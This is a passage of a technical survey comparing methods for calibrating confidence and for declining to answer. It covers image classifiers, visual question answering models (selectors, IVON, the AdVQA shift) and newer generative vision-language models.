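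The relation between accuracy and calibration can also depend on how researchers estimate ECE. Among the BiT networks, its direction changed with the number of bins, because sampling noise inflates the estimate more for less accurate networks. With 5,000 bins, the largest number tested, each bin held only eight images.

Galil and colleagues found no general trend in either direction across 523 pretrained classifiers. The overall correlation between accuracy and ECE was close to zero, but many families had a strong correlation of their own. In this table, a positive number means that the more accurate networks in a family tended to have better calibration or a higher AUROC:

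| Family | Networks | Accuracy and calibration | Accuracy and AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT (transformers) | 28 | 0.89 | −0.68 |
| NFNet (convolutional) | 13 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| ViT (the best-performing group) | 31 | −0.17 | 0.84 |
| ResNet (convolutional) | 33 | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| DLA (convolutional) | 10 | −0.90 | 0.64 |
| RegNetY (convolutional) | 12 | −0.98 | −0.03 |

More accurate RegNetY networks tend to be worse calibrated, while more accurate XCiT networks tend to be better calibrated, so studying only one family would give a misleading picture of how accuracy relates to calibration. Some of this variation may be overconfidence or underconfidence that a single temperature can correct. Minderer and colleagues found that trends within families became much more consistent after temperature scaling.

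Small differences in calibration may matter less than accuracy when choosing a network. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT networks, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. They assigned one penalty to wrong answers and another to declining to answer. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty at every ratio of the two they tested, as long as the system declined no more than about 70% of the images. Accuracy also mattered more than calibration in the other network families they studied.

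### Vision transformers, training and distillation

The best result in Galil and colleagues' survey came from a ViT that could classify 47% of ImageNet images with 99% accuracy, or 80% with 95% accuracy. No network outside the ViT family could classify more than 30% with 99% accuracy. ViTs also had the best AUROC and ECE.

Architecture alone can't explain this, because other ViTs did no better than ordinary networks. Galil and colleagues compared seven training recipes for ViTs and found that three produced excellent uncertainty estimates and four did not. Pretraining didn't separate the two groups, since one successful recipe used none and one unsuccessful recipe used a large pretraining set. The optimizer and the method of altering training images didn't separate them either. The only remaining difference was that the successful recipes processed 4,096 images per training step and the others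 at most 2,048. Galil and colleagues doubt that this is enough to explain such a large gap.

Eighteen ViTs in the survey did better than Plex L, a large modified ViT designed to give good uncertainty estimates and trained on far more data, 4 billion images. Plex L reached an AUROC of 0.877, while the best ViT reached 0.885 with fewer weights. One of the 18 had only 22 million weights.

Later work suggests that part of the ViTs' lead came from the scale of their logits. When Cattelan and Silva tuned the formula that turns logits into confidences, differences between classifiers of similar accuracy mostly disappeared. Even EfficientNet-V2-XL, which had the lowest AUROC in the survey, improved greatly. Galil and colleagues had found that ViTs kept their lead after temperature scaling, but using one temperature for all images is a more limited correction than rescaling each image's logits separately.

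Distillation gave a larger typical improvement in AUROC and ECE than any other training technique in the survey, including adversarial training, extra pretraining and learning from partly labeled data. In distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a trained "teacher" network, usually while also learning from the ordinary labels. When Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks with the same architecture and the same training apart from distillation, the distilled network nearly always had the higher AUROC.

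Students often improved even when their teacher had much worse uncertainty estimates. In one set of experiments, the student was a copy of the teacher with some parts pruned, and it still did better than the teacher. Galil and colleagues could not explain why. Distillation also changes which answers are right, so a higher AUROC alone doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from better confidences.

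### Do separate scores measure separate kinds of uncertainty?

A method that samples several predictions can split its uncertainty into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

The average entropy is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguous images, and the disagreement is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training. Suppose there are only two classes. If ten versions of a network all give "desk" a probability of 0.5, the average entropy is 0.693 and the disagreement is 0. If five versions give it 0.99 and five give it 0.01, the total is still 0.693, but the average entropy is 0.056 and the disagreement is 0.637.

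The formula separates these invented cases perfectly, but not real photographs. Mucsányi and colleagues applied it to twelve methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between the two parts, so an image with a high value for one nearly always had a high value for the other. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

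They also tested each kind of uncertainty directly. For aleatoric uncertainty, they checked whether scores were higher for images that the human annotators of the ReaL labels disagreed on. For almost all methods, the rank correlation between the scores and this disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46. For epistemic uncertainty, they checked whether scores were higher for artificially corrupted images than for clean ones.

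The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from the typical representations of the known classes, was best at detecting corrupted images. Its advantage was partly unfair, because it had been tuned on the same corruptions at the same strength, and its lead disappeared at the next strength. Even so, its score was almost unrelated to the annotators' disagreement and had a correlation of only 0.15 with the ordinary network's uncertainty. The scores from these two methods were therefore much less correlated than the two parts of one formula.

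A common way to combine the two scores is to decline if epistemic uncertainty is above a threshold and otherwise use the softmax probabilities. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, object that this rule can reject unusual images that are easy to classify, and that when it declines, it does so with complete certainty. They instead convert the epistemic score into an extra logit for "none of these classes". They fit the conversion by relabeling the 5% of held-out images with the highest epistemic uncertainty as this extra class. One softmax over all the logits then gives a probability for each class and for declining.

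### Calibration on corrupted images

Temperature scaling assumes that future images will resemble the ones used to fit the temperature. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when they don't. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ordinary ImageNet images and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of the test set, made with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. These are the medians over the 80 versions:

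| Method | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 10.2% | 2.91 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2% | 2.84 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.3% | 3.05 | 0.754 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 3.2% | 2.45 | 0.667 |

Temperature scaling worked well for mild corruption, but its ECE rose sharply with stronger corruption. On the worst quarter of the test sets, its ECE was at least 12.9%, compared with at least 5.3% for the ensemble. The ensemble was also the most accurate method on corrupted images, so its lower NLL and Brier score reflect both higher accuracy and better calibration.

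Ovadia and colleagues conclude that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling, but on ImageNet the table supports this only for ECE. Dropout's NLL and Brier score were worse than even the ordinary network's, so its better calibration did not make its probabilities better overall.

They also concluded that good calibration on ordinary test images does not usually carry over to shifted ones. Minderer and colleagues compared architectures and found that it does carry over. The networks with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best combinations on newly collected photographs, on drawings and sculptures, and on photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong. The two findings are compatible because temperature scaling can correct a network's confidence on clean images without changing how it responds to unfamiliar ones, whereas a different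 architecture may respond differently to both.

Larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images, but in most families they were better calibrated when the images were strongly corrupted.

Corruption seems to harm ranking less than calibration. Mucsányi and colleagues found that AUROC stayed almost constant on ImageNet while accuracy fell from about 78% to below 25% at the strongest corruption. They report that ECE was also stable, but the ECE results they show are for the mildest corruption, where Ovadia and colleagues also found low values. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell along with accuracy, so experiments on small images are a poor guide to ImageNet.

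A fixed confidence threshold can become unsafe even when AUROC is stable. Suppose a classifier answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and 60% of its correct predictions and 5% of its wrong ones are above it. With 78% accuracy across all predictions, about 2.3% of the answers it gives are wrong. If corruption lowers that accuracy to 25% and those two shares stay the same, 20% of the answers it gives are wrong.

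## What the VQA 2.0 comparisons found

Three studies have measured how many VQA 2.0 questions a model can answer within a strict error limit. Fan and colleagues did not test this for contextual dropout. Marcus Rohrbach co-wrote all three studies, and they divide the validation questions in the same way, so their figures are easier to compare than most.

Whitehead and colleagues began with four models. This table gives each one's accuracy and its coverage at 1% risk (C@1%), all in percent:

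| Model | Accuracy | MaxProb | Vector scaling | Trained selector | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 64.6 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 60.3 |
| ViLBERT | 67.5 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 11.3 | 63.0 |
| VisualBERT | 68.4 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 64.0 |
| CLIP-ViL | 70.0 | 6.8 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 65.7 |

For CLIP-ViL, a trained selector more than doubles the coverage that MaxProb allows, but still leaves it 50 points short of the best possible.

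ViLBERT is 2.5 points less accurate than CLIP-ViL but has a slightly higher C@1% with MaxProb. The difference is too small to mean much, because ViLBERT's figure comes from one trained network and CLIP-ViL's is an average of ten, one of which reached only 5.0%. Still, at 1% risk, CLIP-ViL's extra accuracy clearly brought no large gain. At 5% risk, CLIP-ViL could answer 34.1% of the questions and ViLBERT 28.6%.

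Part of CLIP-ViL's problem was how its logits were converted to confidences, since vector scaling achieved almost two-thirds of the selector's improvement over MaxProb. CLIP-ViL was also the worst calibrated of the four models, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.197 before vector scaling and 0.152 after. So much of the error may have remained because Whitehead and colleagues fitted the scaling with sigmoids but computed the final confidences with a softmax.

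### The selector's inputs and target

To find out where the selector's advantage comes from, Whitehead and colleagues trained versions of it with different inputs for one CLIP-ViL network. They compared them on the 21,878 questions set aside for checking selectors, where MaxProb had a C@1% of 3.3%:

| Selector's inputs | C@1% | C@5% |
|---|---|---|
| Image features | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Question features | 0.0 | 10.8 |
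| Answer logits | 5.1 | 34.6 |
| Image features that depend on the question | 11.4 | 35.3 |
| Combined image and question features | 13.3 | 32.9 |
| All except the plain image features | 12.9 | 36.3 |
| The same, with a right-or-wrong target | 6.5 | 34.9 |

A selector that receives only the logits does little better than MaxProb at 1% risk. Most of the gain comes from features that combine the picture and the question. The difference between a C@1% of 13.3% and one of 12.9% is too small to matter on a set of this size, where a score of 13% allows a total error of about 28 answers. Whitehead and colleagues kept the full set of inputs because it did well at every risk level.

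The selector can answer 10.8% of the questions at 5% risk using the question features alone. Some kinds of question are evidently easy enough that their wording predicts a correct answer, but not reliably enough to meet a 1% risk limit.

The last two rows differ only in the training target. Predicting the graded VQA accuracy gave a C@1% of 12.9%, about twice what a right-or-wrong target gave. The graded target preserves differences between partly correct answers that a right-or-wrong target discards. If an answer that matches a single annotator and has an accuracy of 0.3 counts as right, the selector learns to give it the same score as an answer with an accuracy of 1, despite its error of 0.7. If only full marks count as right, the selector learns to give an answer with an accuracy of 0.9 the same score as one with an accuracy of 0.

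The selector can also correct for a softmax splitting probability between synonyms. It receives all the answer scores, so it can learn that similar scores for "sunny", "clear" and "nice" usually go with a right answer. With thresholds chosen for a penalty of 100 per wrong answer, CLIP-ViL's selector answered 2.4 times as many questions as MaxProb in the hardest category, but only 1.1 times as many of the questions that people could answer without the picture.

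The selector learned from 86,138 questions that the MaxProb model never used, which may have given it an unfair advantage. Whitehead and colleagues checked this by adding those questions to CLIP-ViL's training data. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 70.5%, and C@1% rose from 3.3% to 6.6%, about half of what the selector achieved with the same data. At 20% risk, the extra training data helped slightly more than the selector did.

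### Learning from other networks' mistakes

Questions set aside to train the selector can't be used to train the VQA network. But if both are trained on the same questions, the network will have partly memorized the answers and will make fewer mistakes on them than on new questions, so the selector learns to overestimate how reliable its answers are. Dancette and colleagues found that CLIP-ViL scored 87.4% on its training questions and 70.7% on the test questions.

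Their solution, Learning from Your Peers, takes the selector's targets from other networks:

1. Divide all the training questions into ten parts that share no photographs.
2. Train ten networks, each on nine of the parts.
3. Have each network answer the questions in the part it has not seen, and record the graded accuracy of every answer.
4. Train the final network on all ten parts and freeze it.
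5. Train the selector on all ten parts, with the accuracies from step 3 as its targets.

The selector therefore learns which questions are hard for networks of this type that weren't trained on them, even if the final network has memorized the answers. The ten extra networks aren't needed at test time.

Dancette and colleagues compared this with the alternatives on CLIP-ViL and two sizes of OFA, a network that produces its answer word by word but can choose only from a fixed list. The C@1% figures, in percent, are:

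| Network | MaxProb | Selector, separate questions | Selector, same questions | Selector, peers' targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | 5.5 | 15.8 | 6.5 | 18.4 |
| OFA-Base | 14.9 | 23.8 | 26.6 | 27.7 |
| OFA-Large | 16.3 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 32.9 |

For CLIP-ViL, the selector hardly works without the peers' targets, but with them it is the best in its row. For OFA, which memorizes less, training the selector on the same questions already works, and the peers add 1.1 to 1.5 points. That is a small gain for ten extra training runs, although OFA-Base did almost as well with two peers (27.6%) as with ten (27.7%).

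A trained selector can make up for a much smaller network. OFA-Medium, with 93 million weights and 71.3% accuracy, reached a C@1% of 19.7% using the peer method. OFA-Large has five times as many weights and an accuracy of about 78%, but with MaxProb it reached 16.3% or 20.6%, depending on the training data. The lower figure came from the larger training set, even though that set slightly improved the network's accuracy.

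Training the network and the selector at the same time left OFA-Base's accuracy almost unchanged but cut its C@1% from 26.6% to 16.0%. Dancette and colleagues suggest that the selector performs poorly because its inputs and targets keep changing while the network is still being trained.

### Adding questions written to defeat the model

Dancette and colleagues also tested mixtures with up to 67% of questions from AdVQA, the set written to make VQA models fail. The photographs come from the same collection as those in VQA 2.0, so only the questions are unusual. None of the AdVQA questions went into training. With OFA-Large, C@1% fell as follows:

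| Share of AdVQA | Accuracy | MaxProb | Selector, separate questions | Selector, peers' targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8 | 16.3 | 30.9 | 32.9 |
| 10% | 74.8 | 1.3 | 23.5 | 25.4 |
| 33% | 67.8 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 62.9 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| 67% | 57.5 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The accuracies are for the network trained on all the questions. The one trained with separate questions differs by at most 0.3 points.)

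When 10% of the questions come from AdVQA, accuracy drops by only three points, but MaxProb loses more than 90% of its coverage. The model evidently gives confident wrong answers to some of the new questions, and a few of these are enough to exceed a 1% error limit. Both selectors keep far more of their coverage at this level. When half or more of the questions come from AdVQA, the peer method does worse than the older one, which learned from the network's mistakes on unseen questions.

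Dancette and colleagues combined peers' targets for most of the data with the network's own mistakes for the rest. At a 50% share, this raised OFA-Large's C@1% to 5.1% and improved its Effective Reliability, which subtracts a set penalty for each wrong answer. The same combination lowered OFA-Base's Effective Reliability.

The thresholds were chosen on ordinary VQA 2.0 questions, and each wrong answer carried a penalty of 100. On the half-and-half mixture, OFA-Large with the peer method had an Effective Reliability of −29.5%, far below the zero it would have scored by declining every question. CLIP-ViL with the same method scored about zero, although its accuracy on that mixture was nine points lower. OFA-Large did worse because its threshold let through too many confident errors.

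Lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the loss of coverage. Dancette and colleagues also mixed VQA 2.0 with VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people using their phones. OFA-Base was less accurate on an equal mixture with VizWiz (48.1%) than on an equal mixture with AdVQA (59.6%), but its C@1% was higher with VizWiz (11.8%) than with AdVQA (4.0%). The phone pictures look different from the training photographs, which probably makes it easier for the selector to give them low scores.

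Two attempts to help the selector recognize unusual questions had little effect. One gave it a measure of how far each input lay from the training data, and the other added unusual questions from other data sets to its training. *SIEVES* (2026) uses AdVQA to test when newer vision-language models should decline to answer, but it counts an answer as right only if it matches the most frequent human answer, so its coverages can't be compared with those reported here.

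### Variational training with BEiT-3

A selector leaves the network as it is. Wieczorek and colleagues, whose study appeared in a journal in April 2026, instead changed how the network learns. They fine-tuned BEiT-3 and the smaller ViLT with the variational optimizer IVON, and compared the results with networks trained by the standard optimizer, AdamW. Each figure is an average of three training runs. These are the results for BEiT-3 large:

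| Method | Passes | Accuracy | ECE | C@1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 78.59% | 0.039 | 32.15% |
| AdamW with Monte Carlo dropout | 64 | 78.41% | 0.018 | 34.52% |
| IVON with sampling | 64 | 78.89% | 0.018 | 37.05% |

IVON's 0.3-point lead over AdamW in accuracy amounts to about 320 of the 106,338 test questions, while its lead in C@1% amounts to about 5,200. Even a perfect selector would gain only a few hundred questions from such a small rise in accuracy, so most of the improvement in C@1% must come from ranking the answers better by confidence. Dropout and IVON differ by 2.5 points in C@1% but have the same ECE, so ECE alone would not show this difference.

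BEiT-3 base improved in the same way. Its C@1% rose from 18.6% to 24.7%, and its accuracy rose by 0.2 points. ViLT improved too, but its IVON results combine sampling with dropout at test time, so they don't show the effect of sampling alone.

The size of these gains changed between versions of the study. The first version of *Variational Visual Question Answering* (Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues, 2025) reported BEiT-3 large results from a single training run, with a C@1% of 28.4% for AdamW and 37.0% for IVON, a gap of 8.6 points. In a later version with three runs, the gap was 4.9 points, almost entirely because AdamW's figure had risen. Other changes between the versions may have contributed, but a single run of a large network is clearly weak evidence about C@1%.

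### How much vector scaling and ensembles narrow the gap

AdamW's disadvantage is partly one of poorly scaled confidences, which are cheap to correct. Wieczorek and colleagues applied vector scaling to every method, and separately built ensembles of three networks:

| BEiT-3 large, C@1% | One network | With vector scaling | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 32.15 | 34.52 | 36.95 |
| AdamW with Monte Carlo dropout | 34.52 | 36.07 | 38.12 |
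| IVON with sampling | 37.05 | 37.79 | 37.97 |

Vector scaling reduced IVON's lead over AdamW from 4.9 points to 3.3. The scaled AdamW network matched the unscaled dropout result using one pass instead of 64. IVON's mean network reached 36.2% with vector scaling, slightly more than dropout with vector scaling.

Ensembling AdamW networks removes most of IVON's remaining advantage. An ensemble of three has almost the same C@1% as one IVON network with 64 samples, and higher accuracy (79.45% against 78.89%). For a system that answers many questions, running three passes instead of 64 could well make up for the extra training. At 0.5% risk, the single IVON network still has slightly higher coverage than the ensemble (28.1% against 26.5%).

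On the smaller ViLT, an ensemble of three AdamW networks had a coverage at 1% risk (C@1%) of 12.3%, compared with 20.1% for an ensemble of three IVON networks. Ensembling therefore cannot always replace variational training.

A trained selector did better than either on BEiT-3 large, with a C@1% of 39.5% and an ECE of 0.011. But as with BEiT-3 base, the selector's network was more accurate than the AdamW network to begin with (79.45% against 78.59%), which may explain some of its lead over IVON. Nobody has reported a selector trained on top of an IVON network, although Wieczorek and colleagues suggest trying this.

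### Subtracting the spread

IVON's coverage figures use the selector whose score is the mean of the sampled probabilities minus their standard deviation. If the sampled probabilities were normally distributed, about 84% of them would be above this score, so it is a cautious estimate of the probability.

In the 2025 version, the subtraction raised C@1% from 36.1% to 37.0% for BEiT-3 large, from 24.1% to 25.0% for BEiT-3 base, and by only 0.2 points for ViLT. At 5% risk, coverage fell very slightly for all three models. IVON therefore had most of its advantage over AdamW even with the plain average.

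The effect is probably small because the standard deviation adds little information to the mean. Wieczorek and colleagues found that the two add up to roughly 1 for answers with a mean probability above 0.8. If they added up to exactly 1, the score (the mean minus the standard deviation) would equal twice the mean minus 1, and it would rank answers in the same order as the mean alone. Subtracting the standard deviation therefore matters only for answers whose standard deviation is unusually large or small for their mean.

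### Which questions the variational model answers

Wieczorek and colleagues also repeated the AdVQA experiment with BEiT-3 large. The C@1% figures are again in percent:

| Share of AdVQA | AdamW | IVON with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.2 | 37.3 |
| 10% | 25.4 | 30.2 |
| 33% | 11.0 | 15.8 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| 67% | 2.6 | 6.5 |

As the share of AdVQA questions rises, coverage falls sharply with both optimizers, but IVON's lead stays at four to five percentage points. Its relative lead therefore grows, from about a sixth more questions covered on pure VQA 2.0 to two and a half times as many when two-thirds of the questions are from AdVQA.

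The 2025 version compares IVON's 11.4% on the half-and-half mixture with the 3.5% that Dancette and colleagues reached with OFA-Large and the peer method. But BEiT-3 trained with AdamW, without a selector, later averaged 6.0% on that mixture. Much of the apparent advantage over the earlier work therefore comes from the different network.

Breaking the coverage down by type of question shows where the extra answers come from. On pure VQA 2.0, with one threshold for all questions, the two methods answered these shares of each type:

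| Question type | Share of questions | AdamW | IVON with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 38% | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| Number | 13% | 6.5% | 13.2% |
| Other | 49% | 20.0% | 26.7% |

Nearly two-thirds of the additional questions IVON answered are in the "other" category. When half the questions came from AdVQA, the AdamW network answered 16.3% of yes/no questions, 1.5% of "other" questions and practically no number questions. A model can therefore meet its 1% limit while being almost useless for counting questions.

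Risk also exceeded the limit when the threshold was chosen on validation data. For BEiT-3 large, thresholds set for 1% risk gave an actual risk of 1.17% to 1.23% on the ordinary test questions, with hardly any difference between methods. Better uncertainty estimates let the model answer more questions but did not bring the actual risk closer to the target.

### When to stop training

Fine-tuning makes several passes through the training data, and researchers usually keep the version of the network that does best on validation questions. Wieczorek and colleagues found that which version is best depends heavily on the measure. With both AdamW and IVON, coverage at low risk began to fall first as training went on, then coverage at higher risk, and finally accuracy. The version with the highest accuracy or the lowest validation loss was therefore often one whose coverage at low risk was already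 falling.

The small error allowance may explain this. At a C@1% of 32%, BEiT-3 large answers about 34,000 questions, and their total error can't exceed about 340. If further training makes the network confident in wrong answers to 50 questions it would previously have declined, those errors use up about 15% of the allowance. Accuracy doesn't change if its answers to those questions were already wrong, and falls by only 0.05 points if they were right.

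Wieczorek and colleagues therefore kept the version with the highest average coverage at risks of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and did so for both optimizers. This makes their own comparison fairer but complicates comparisons with other papers. Dancette and colleagues, for example, stopped training their selectors when the area under the risk-coverage curve, which takes in every level of coverage, was lowest. A network chosen for accuracy could have lower coverage at 1% risk than one chosen for coverage, even if the same method produced both.

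## Confidence in models that write their answers

The VQA models compared so far, including OFA, choose from a fixed list of answers. Newer vision-language models such as Qwen, Gemma and Gemini can write any answer. They produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities don't give a single probability for an answer, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. If a model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.5 and "couch" 0.4, the probability for the object is 0.9, but the probability for the word "sofa" is only 0.5.

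### Deciding whether a written answer is right

The official VQA score would give "It looks white to me" zero even if all ten annotators wrote "white". *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model, GPT-3.5, to rate how well an answer agrees in meaning with the annotators' answers. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) counts an answer as right if it contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains it. That rule accepts full sentences, but it would also accept "snow" for "no", and it still rejects synonyms.

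Errors in the rule matter most at strict risk limits. If the rule rejects 2% of correct answers at every level of confidence, even a model that is always right has a measured risk of about 2%, and its coverage at 1% risk (C@1%) is practically zero.

Models that write their own answers can also decline to answer in words, for example by replying that the picture is too blurred. A scoring rule has to count such replies as declined questions rather than wrong answers.

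### Four sources of confidence

The first source of confidence is the probability of each token in the answer. Multiplying these probabilities penalizes long answers, since five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59. Many researchers therefore use an average, which is 0.9 in this example. Neither method adds up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. Some companies also withhold token probabilities, as Google does for the Gemini models that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in *VLM-UQBench*.

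Agreement among sampled answers can measure confidence without access to the model's probabilities. Semantic entropy, a common version, groups answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares of the samples. If ten samples include six "sofa", two "couch" and two "chair", then "sofa" and "couch" form one group with 80% of the samples, "chair" forms another with 20%, and the entropy is 0.50. Without grouping, it would be 0.95.

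A researcher can also measure a model's confidence by showing it the question and its own answer, asking whether the answer is correct, and taking the probability of "yes". Srinivasan and colleagues found that this method gave the lowest calibration error for two of three models, BLIP2 and InstructBLIP, but that the average token probability gave a lower error for the third, LLaVA-1.5.

Finally, a model can state its confidence in words, such as "8 out of 10".

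Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, compared several of these sources on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs that require outside knowledge. These are the AUROCs for five models:

| Source | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemma 3 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.612 | 0.508 | 0.634 | 0.556 | 0.593 |
| Stated confidence | 0.635 | 0.654 | 0.580 | 0.700 | 0.630 |
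| Semantic entropy | 0.702 | 0.732 | 0.622 | 0.746 | 0.775 |
| Visual semantic entropy | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.724 | 0.798 | 0.792 |

Agreement does best for four of the five models even before the improvement in the last row. But it can mislead when a model repeats the same mistake. In one example, the right answer is "bag" but every sample is "pouch", so the entropy is zero. Visual semantic entropy adds slight random noise to the photograph before each sample, which produces "bag" and "pocket" as well. It also accounts for how much the groups differ in meaning. Most of the benefit for Qwen2.5-VL comes from the noise, which alone raises the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy from 0.702 to 0.761.

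*Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) weights token probabilities by each token's importance and its connection to the image. The resulting uncertainty score beats other token-based scores, though semantic entropy is still slightly better on some data sets.

Answer length can look like a good uncertainty score. Wang and colleagues tested how well different scores separate poor photographs from clear ones. For Gemma 4 12B, answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. The model refused to answer 71% of the questions about poor photographs, which may explain much of the result for length. After the researchers controlled for length, the best sampling-based score reached only 0.67.

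### Which scores still apply

Expected calibration error (ECE) needs a confidence between 0 and 1 and a verdict on each answer. C@R needs only a ranking and an error for each answer. Negative log-likelihood (NLL), as defined for classifiers, needs the probability of the true answer, which most of these sources don't provide:

| Source | ECE | NLL of the reference answer | C@R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | yes | yes, but only for one exact wording | yes |
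| Share of samples that agree | yes | a rough estimate, infinite if no sample matches | yes, with many ties |
| Semantic entropy | no, unless converted to a probability | no | yes |
| Model's judgment of its answer | yes | no | yes |
| Stated confidence | yes | no | yes, with many ties |

In the sofa example, the NLL is 0.69 if the reference is "sofa" and 0.92 if it is "couch", although the meaning they share has a probability of 0.9, which would give an NLL of 0.11. An alternative is to score only whether the answer is right, using −log(confidence) for right answers and −log(1 − confidence) for wrong ones. This works for every source that gives a confidence between 0 and 1, but a single wrong answer with a confidence of 1 makes the average infinite.

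Tied confidence scores are a serious problem when the allowed risk is low. Suppose all ten samples agree on 600 of 1,000 questions, and 3% of those answers are wrong. The 600 answers have the same confidence, so no threshold can separate them, and C@1% is zero. A confidence stated on a scale from 0 to 10 has the same problem.

### Greedy decoding and calibration

How a model picks its tokens also affects accuracy. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, link the choice to calibration. They define calibration error as the average gap between the model's probability for an answer and the true probability that the answer is right. It follows that

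greedy accuracy ≥ average probability of greedy answers − their calibration error

sampling accuracy ≤ average probability of sampled answers + their calibration error

Suppose greedy answers have an average probability of 0.80 and a calibration error of 0.05, while sampled answers have an average probability of 0.62 and a calibration error of 0.08. Greedy accuracy is then at least 75%, and sampling accuracy is at most 70%. With larger calibration errors the two ranges could overlap, and we could not tell from these figures which method is more accurate.

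The true probabilities are unknown, so researchers estimate these errors from labeled examples. Errors that cancel within bins could make the condition seem satisfied when it isn't. The argument also concerns the most probable whole answer, which greedy decoding can miss when an answer has several tokens.

In the experiments, greedy decoding usually scored higher than sampling. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, it scored 83.1% on questions about charts, compared with 81.1% for the best sampling method. The main exception was LLaVA-1.5, whose top answers were less well calibrated. With this model, one sampling method scored 35.7% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, compared with 34.8% for greedy decoding.

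For models that reason before answering, Chen and colleagues sample the reasoning, then choose the most probable token at each step of the answer. This raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on BLINK, a test of visual perception, from 46.1% with ordinary sampling to 48.3%.

Ta and colleagues generate the greedy answer first and keep it. They then draw ten more samples and measure agreement only to estimate how uncertain that answer is, so the sampling doesn't affect accuracy.

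### VL-Calibration

Stated confidence is easy to train because the model can receive a reward for getting it right. An earlier method called RLCR gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, argue that a single confidence mixes up two kinds of mistake, misreading the picture and reasoning badly about it. Their models work in stages:

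1. Describe the picture and give a visual confidence, v.
2. Reason about the question and give a reasoning confidence, r.
3. Answer, with an overall confidence of 2vr / (v + r).

This average stays close to the lower of the two numbers. With v = 0.9 and r = 0.3, it is 0.45, not 0.60.

No data set labels whether each description is correct, so the researchers estimate correctness. They hide 80% of the picture and measure how much the token probabilities in the description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the picture. They combine this measure with the entropy of the tokens and reward the model for matching its visual confidence to the combined score. They also adjust the penalty for wrong answers token by token, so that uncertain parts of the description are penalized more.

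They trained Qwen3-VL models on 12,000 problems and tested them on thirteen benchmarks, mostly mathematics and other reasoning tasks. VQA 2.0 was not among them. These are the averages for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| RLCR | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| RLCR with two confidences | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

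Much of the fall in ECE from 0.421 to 0.098 may come from better answers. If an overconfident model kept the same confidences but its accuracy rose by 21 points, its ECE would fall by up to 0.21, about two-thirds of the improvement. The comparison with RLCR is more informative, because a 2.3-point gain in accuracy can't explain a 6.9-point drop in ECE. The third row shows that asking for two confidences doesn't help by itself, so the improvement came from the extra training signals.

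The results were quite different on A-OKVQA, the benchmark most like VQA 2.0. The untrained model's stated confidence was already about right on average (ECE 0.022), but it separated right from wrong answers poorly (AUROC 0.584). Training lowered ECE only to 0.017 but raised AUROC to 0.695.

### Does confidence depend on the written reasoning?

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models base their confidence on the reasoning they write. On ten of the same benchmarks, VL-Calibration lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.432 to 0.116 and raised its AUROC from 0.537 to 0.764, but it did not improve the link between confidence and reasoning.

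In one test, all of the model's written reasoning was hidden from it before it gave its confidence. If the confidence depended on sound reasoning, it should have dropped. Before training with VL-Calibration, it fell by an average of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, but after training it rose by 0.012. Hiding all the reasoning creates an unusual input, so this rise alone is weak evidence that the trained model's confidence does not depend on sound reasoning.

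A second test avoids that problem by comparing correct text with text containing one deliberate error, such as a wrong color, a faulty calculation or a wrong final answer. Confidence was higher for the correct version by only 0.059 in the untrained model and 0.053 in the trained model.

Yang and colleagues also looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck". At least one appeared in 57% of the trained model's responses, but the model's confidence did not systematically drop afterward.

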